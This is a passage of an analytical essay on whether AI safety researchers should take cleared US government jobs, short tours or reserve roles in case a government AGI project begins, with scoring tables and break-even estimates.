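When a government AGI project becomes less likely, the long cleared career drops from second place to last. The two-year tour's ranking changes least, because it is never the best choice but is rarely a bad one.

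The developer job's lead depends mostly on one score, the 4 for lightly governed development. Yoshua Bengio would dispute that score because he thinks safety work at these companies isn't slowing the race enough. If the score were 2, the developer job's averages would fall to 2.85 and 2.52, and the job would lose nearly all of its lead in the first case and all of it in the second.

The cleared career's score of 1 in the same future may also be too low. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. An NSA employee who helped companies protect their weights might deserve a 3, because the particular post matters more here than whether it needs a clearance. The long cleared career would then average 3.50 and 3.23, close to the developer job's averages.

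Scores for the licensed future also depend on secrecy. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found in August that the government's process for frontier models was confidential. If it stays that way, people in unclassified posts may help write the public rules without seeing how officials apply them, and their score of 4 would be too high. The 4 would be about right if Congress passes a licensing law with published criteria.

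The five futures leave out at least one possibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a world in which countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Intelligence and military cyber staff would be central to that, so a long cleared career would score highly for influence. A safety researcher might still not want the work, since the same analysis rates the risks of that world as moderate or high on three of its four measures.

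One future can also turn into another. The analysis lists "untenable" among the drawbacks of light-touch governance. If companies develop AI freely until a disaster and officials then impose licences or take over, a researcher needs a career that keeps its value through the change. A career may also affect which future arrives. A congressional aide who makes an international agreement slightly more likely could do more good than the table suggests, because its scores don't include that effect.

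### Payoffs that fail together

A cleared career has some value in a state laboratory, in a consortium and under licensing. But it is a weaker hedge than it might seem, because in all three cases the administration of the day must trust the cleared worker and her agency must keep its role.

Suppose that in each of these three futures there is a 40 per cent chance that she can't use her position. If the reasons were unrelated, the chance that she couldn't use it in any of them would be about 6 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all depend on whether the same White House distrusts her, it is 40 per cent. Her average benefit is the same either way, but her career is a much poorer hedge in the second case.

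Recent events suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. The Director of National Intelligence, who already oversaw intelligence on foreign AI, has also held the White House's AI portfolio since October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A specialist whose views he disliked could therefore lose influence over both foreign intelligence and domestic policy, even if she changed agencies.

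NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in the security agencies, also links the agencies' decisions. Its rule on ending contracts with companies that defy its policies covers subcontractors too, and it requires an agency head who grants a waiver to tell two of the president's top advisers in writing within 30 days. An agency could still work with a company the president disliked, but not without his advisers knowing. Someone who had joined the agency from that company would probably find this uncomfortable.

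Political damage can be temporary. By June 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, had turned back to recruitment, as Newhouse (2026) described in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. It used websites for students, shared job postings and technology programmes, as the Biden administration had. A specialist who lost her job in the cuts might therefore get another, but the two-year limit on returning easily with an old clearance would still have started the day she left.

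The other careers also have shared risks. The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic hurt the company's government business and probably cost Collin Burns the top job at CAISI, but Anthropic's safety researchers could continue most of their work. Congressional staff jobs depend on elections, though a staffer in the opposition party may gain influence when the White House changes hands. Someone who wants a hedge against a hostile administration would do better with a job that doesn't depend on the executive branch.

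### Can she wait outside?

Normal procedures are too slow for someone who waits until a crisis to apply. LawAI puts expedited hiring at three to six months and a TS/SCI clearance at up to a year or more, so a researcher who applied on the day a project began could easily miss most of its first year.

The president could greatly shorten the wait for a clearance. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that agencies have sometimes cleared political appointees within weeks or even days. The wait can shrink from months to days when staff know that their agency's head or the White House cares about a case. A project as important as the Manhattan Project would surely get that attention. But small vetting teams can't keep up that pace for long, so officials would have to choose whom to clear first. They would most likely pick the people who built the leading models and a few safety researchers they already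 knew.

An interim clearance lets someone start work after a first check of their paperwork, which can save several months. However, LawAI's interviewees said some agencies restrict employees with interim clearances so heavily that the clearance is of little use.

Where she waits also affects how she could get in. LawAI identified three promising ways to bring in outside experts quickly:

| Route | Who can use it | Main limit |
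|---|---|---|
| Loan from another employer | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Companies can't take part; agreements take time |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | She can't do work that regular employees already do |
| Special "Schedule A" appointment | Varies, often anyone who meets a critical need | The government must pay her full salary |

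A nonprofit such as Redwood Research could in principle lend a researcher to an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, and keep paying her. The nonprofit would first need official certification, and she must have worked there for at least 90 days. OpenAI couldn't use this route because it is a company. Company staff also tend to own shares that create conflicts of interest, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. A researcher who wants to stay outside government but remain available to it is therefore better off at a nonprofit, at least for direct federal employment.

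Someone at an AI company might still do classified work as a contractor. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help the agency evaluate commercial models and make them more secure. Company employees in such positions get much of the value of both an industry career and a national security career, although the arrangement could end if the company fell out with the government.

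LawAI still favours the reserve corps. A reservist could serve up to 130 days a year as a "special government employee", a category with somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. LawAI suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, because former officials warned that civilian reservists from different institutions may not know who is in charge.

### The reserve that the government is building

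NSPM-11 directed OPM to start setting up a reserve of outside experts, the "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", by 3 October 2026, but set no size, budget or completion date. Small Wars Journal called the idea "novel and untested" and expected problems, including with clearance times.

On 1 December, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Washington Sun. The site sought private-sector technology workers who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would explain where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. A spokesperson said that staff had published the draft in error, but that it reflected the president's order.

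The reserve is close to what a safety researcher who wants to wait would need, but the draft requires applicants to be US citizens with security clearances, which could exclude her or limit what she can do. If applicants need a clearance before they apply, the reserve will be open mainly to people who have already done cleared work. If the government plans to sponsor new clearances, as LawAI recommended, many people could join the reserve instead of entering cleared work early.

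Reservists also wouldn't advise on matters tied to their own employers. An OpenAI researcher could be unable to help in a crisis caused by an OpenAI model, even if she understood the model better than anyone else available. A nonprofit researcher with no shares in a developer would have fewer such conflicts, although it is unclear whether the draft's "private-sector" workers include nonprofit staff.

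Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, warned that strict rules apply even to unpaid advisers and said of such arrangements, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists argued that the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. That is a good argument for hiring permanent staff, because someone inside an agency has to notice the problem and call the reservists, but it doesn't show that a particular safety researcher should join that staff.

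If the reserve works, it changes the break-even calculation a lot. Suppose that training and exercises take 2 per cent of a reservist's year, so she achieves 4.9 units if no project starts. If one does start, she has a 15 per cent chance of a relevant post, half the early entrant's chance, and an expected 4.35 units. Compared with ordinary outside research, L is 0.1 and G is 1.35, so the reserve is worth joining if the chance of a project is above 7 per cent. Even if her chance of a post were only 5 per cent, the threshold would rise only to 18 per cent.

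The early entrant with a good job does better than the reservist only if the chance of a project is above 51 per cent. But a reservist may never be called, and if she is, officials who don't know her may ignore her advice. If early entry gave someone an 80 per cent chance of a relevant post and the reserve only 5 per cent, the threshold would fall to 17 per cent. So the case for early entry depends on whether years of working together make officials that much more likely to choose someone, which nobody seems to have measured.

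### Going in for two years

A short tour gives a researcher a clearance and some working relationships, and takes less time from her research than a longer one would. Suppose she applied in December 2026, started in June 2027 and left two years later. Under the current rules, she could return without a full new investigation until June 2031. The Metaculus median dates for the launch of a government project (February 2028) and the first general AI system (November 2030) both fall between her start date and that deadline. If the draft conditions stand, the tour could also qualify her for the reserve.

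The government has several programmes for such tours. The largest is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025 with plans to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one to two years. LawAI noted that this was ambitious, since the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge had hired only about 250 people in a year. The first full group of 1,000 was due by September 2026. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that agencies had taken on about 500 engineers by mid-November. That is half the target, but still a large programme by federal standards.

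Most Tech Force jobs are a poor match for a safety researcher. The programme focuses on modernising government software and speeding up the use of AI, and its published list of projects didn't include testing frontier models. One part, War Force, recruits software engineers for the Defense Department, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. A researcher could spend two years there and leave with a clearance but almost no experience of AI safety policy.

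Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship looks more suitable because it places technical and policy specialists in federal offices that deal with AI security. In June, Horizon suggested that people consider government service "even just as a trial" and thought the next six months might be among the best times to start. Those six months are nearly over, but a trial is still sensible for someone who doesn't know whether an agency would let her do useful work.

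A tour can fail if the clearance arrives too late. Someone who spends six months of a two-year tour on unclassified tasks loses a quarter of the time she wanted for classified work. She should try to get the clearance, or at least an interim one, before she leaves her old job.

For people at companies, the terms are reasonable. Those who join the Tech Force through a partner company have to resign or take unpaid leave, but OPM expects that most can keep their unvested shares. About thirty companies, including OpenAI and xAI, support the programme, and that support can include considering its former members for jobs. This makes it easier to leave government, and an early entrant should leave if she discovers that her agency has no interest in safety.

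The tour also fits into the break-even model. Over four years, a researcher might spend two in a cleared job and two in outside research. If the cleared job is worth 3.5 units, her work averages 4.25 units when no project starts. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of a relevant post if a project does start, because she may be outside government at the time but could return quickly.

| Choice, compared with staying in research | Chance of a relevant post | p* if the cleared job is worth 3.5 | p* if it is worth 1 |
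|---|---|---|---|
| Long cleared career | 30% | 36% | 60% |
| Two-year tour | 20% | 29% | 53% |
| Reserve | 15% | 7% | 7% |

The reserve has the same threshold in both columns because she never takes the cleared job. The tour's threshold of 29 per cent is towards the top of the 10 to 35 per cent range. That figure leaves out anything she learns about government that helps her later, so the true threshold may be lower for someone who plans to work on policy. It may be higher for a technical researcher whose skills would go out of date.

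### How many people should the field place inside?

All these calculations treat one person's choice as separate from everyone else's. People planning for the AI safety field as a whole can view the choice differently, because the first trusted insider in a project is probably worth much more than the twentieth.

Winter and Bullock make a related argument about governments in *Radical Optionality*. They think governments should build the capacity to regulate advanced AI before they know whether they will need it, because institutions take a long time to build and waiting for certainty may leave too little time. They say this would cost mostly public money and put little burden on companies. Given the stakes, they consider almost anything that improves the odds even slightly worth its cost.

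The point about long lead times applies to people as well as institutions. The point about cost applies less well, because early placements take up scarce researchers' time, and a government can find another billion dollars more easily than the field can find another good research lead. The field therefore needs some idea of how many placements are enough.

Suppose the chance of a project is 20 per cent and each person placed early has a 30 per cent chance of a relevant post. The first to get one adds 100 units, and any others add nothing. Without a project, the field loses 1.5 units of research for each person placed, so the expected loss per person is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2 units.

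| People placed early | Chance that at least one gets a relevant post | Expected gain from the last person added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6.0 units |
| 2 | 51% | 4.2 units |
| 5 | 83% | 1.4 units |
| 10 | 97% | 0.2 units |

The fifth person is just worth placing. A sixth would add 1.0 unit, less than the 1.2 lost by placing her. If the jobs were worse and each placement lost 4 units without a project, the field should place only two people. These figures are invented, and a real project would have room for more than one useful insider, so the right number could be twenty instead of five. That would still be a small share of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025.

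A cleared career can therefore be good for the field but poor for most of the people considering it. With a 20 per cent chance of a project, the typical researcher in the earlier example should stay out of cleared work. The first few should still take it, because without them the field would have nobody in place if a project began.

The shared political risks reduce the benefit. If there is a 40 per cent chance that one administration would shut out all the field's people, five placements give only a 50 per cent chance of having someone in a relevant post, and ten give 58 per cent. Adding more people to the same agencies would help very little. The field would do better to spread its people across a nuclear laboratory, the NSA, a civilian department and the cleared staff of a company, and to include people with different past employers and political connections.

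The AI safety field could also reach people who already have clearances. NSPM-11 ordered the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to develop an AI curriculum for their staff that covers what frontier models can do and where they fail. A safety researcher who helped write one good unit on deceptive behaviour might inform hundreds of officials who will still be there if a government AGI project starts. They wouldn't understand the subject as well as she does, but the field would lose only a few weeks of her time.

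The best candidates for the few places worth filling are US citizens who have some background in security, whose research others could take over, and who don't expect to need a public voice. They lose little by going. A leading interpretability researcher meets few of these conditions, even if an agency wants her. It is harder to tell when enough people have gone. People in secret posts often can't say much about their work, so a newcomer can't easily find out whether she would be the second person in place or the thirtieth. Career advisers and funders who talk to many applicants are probably the only people who could keep even a rough count.
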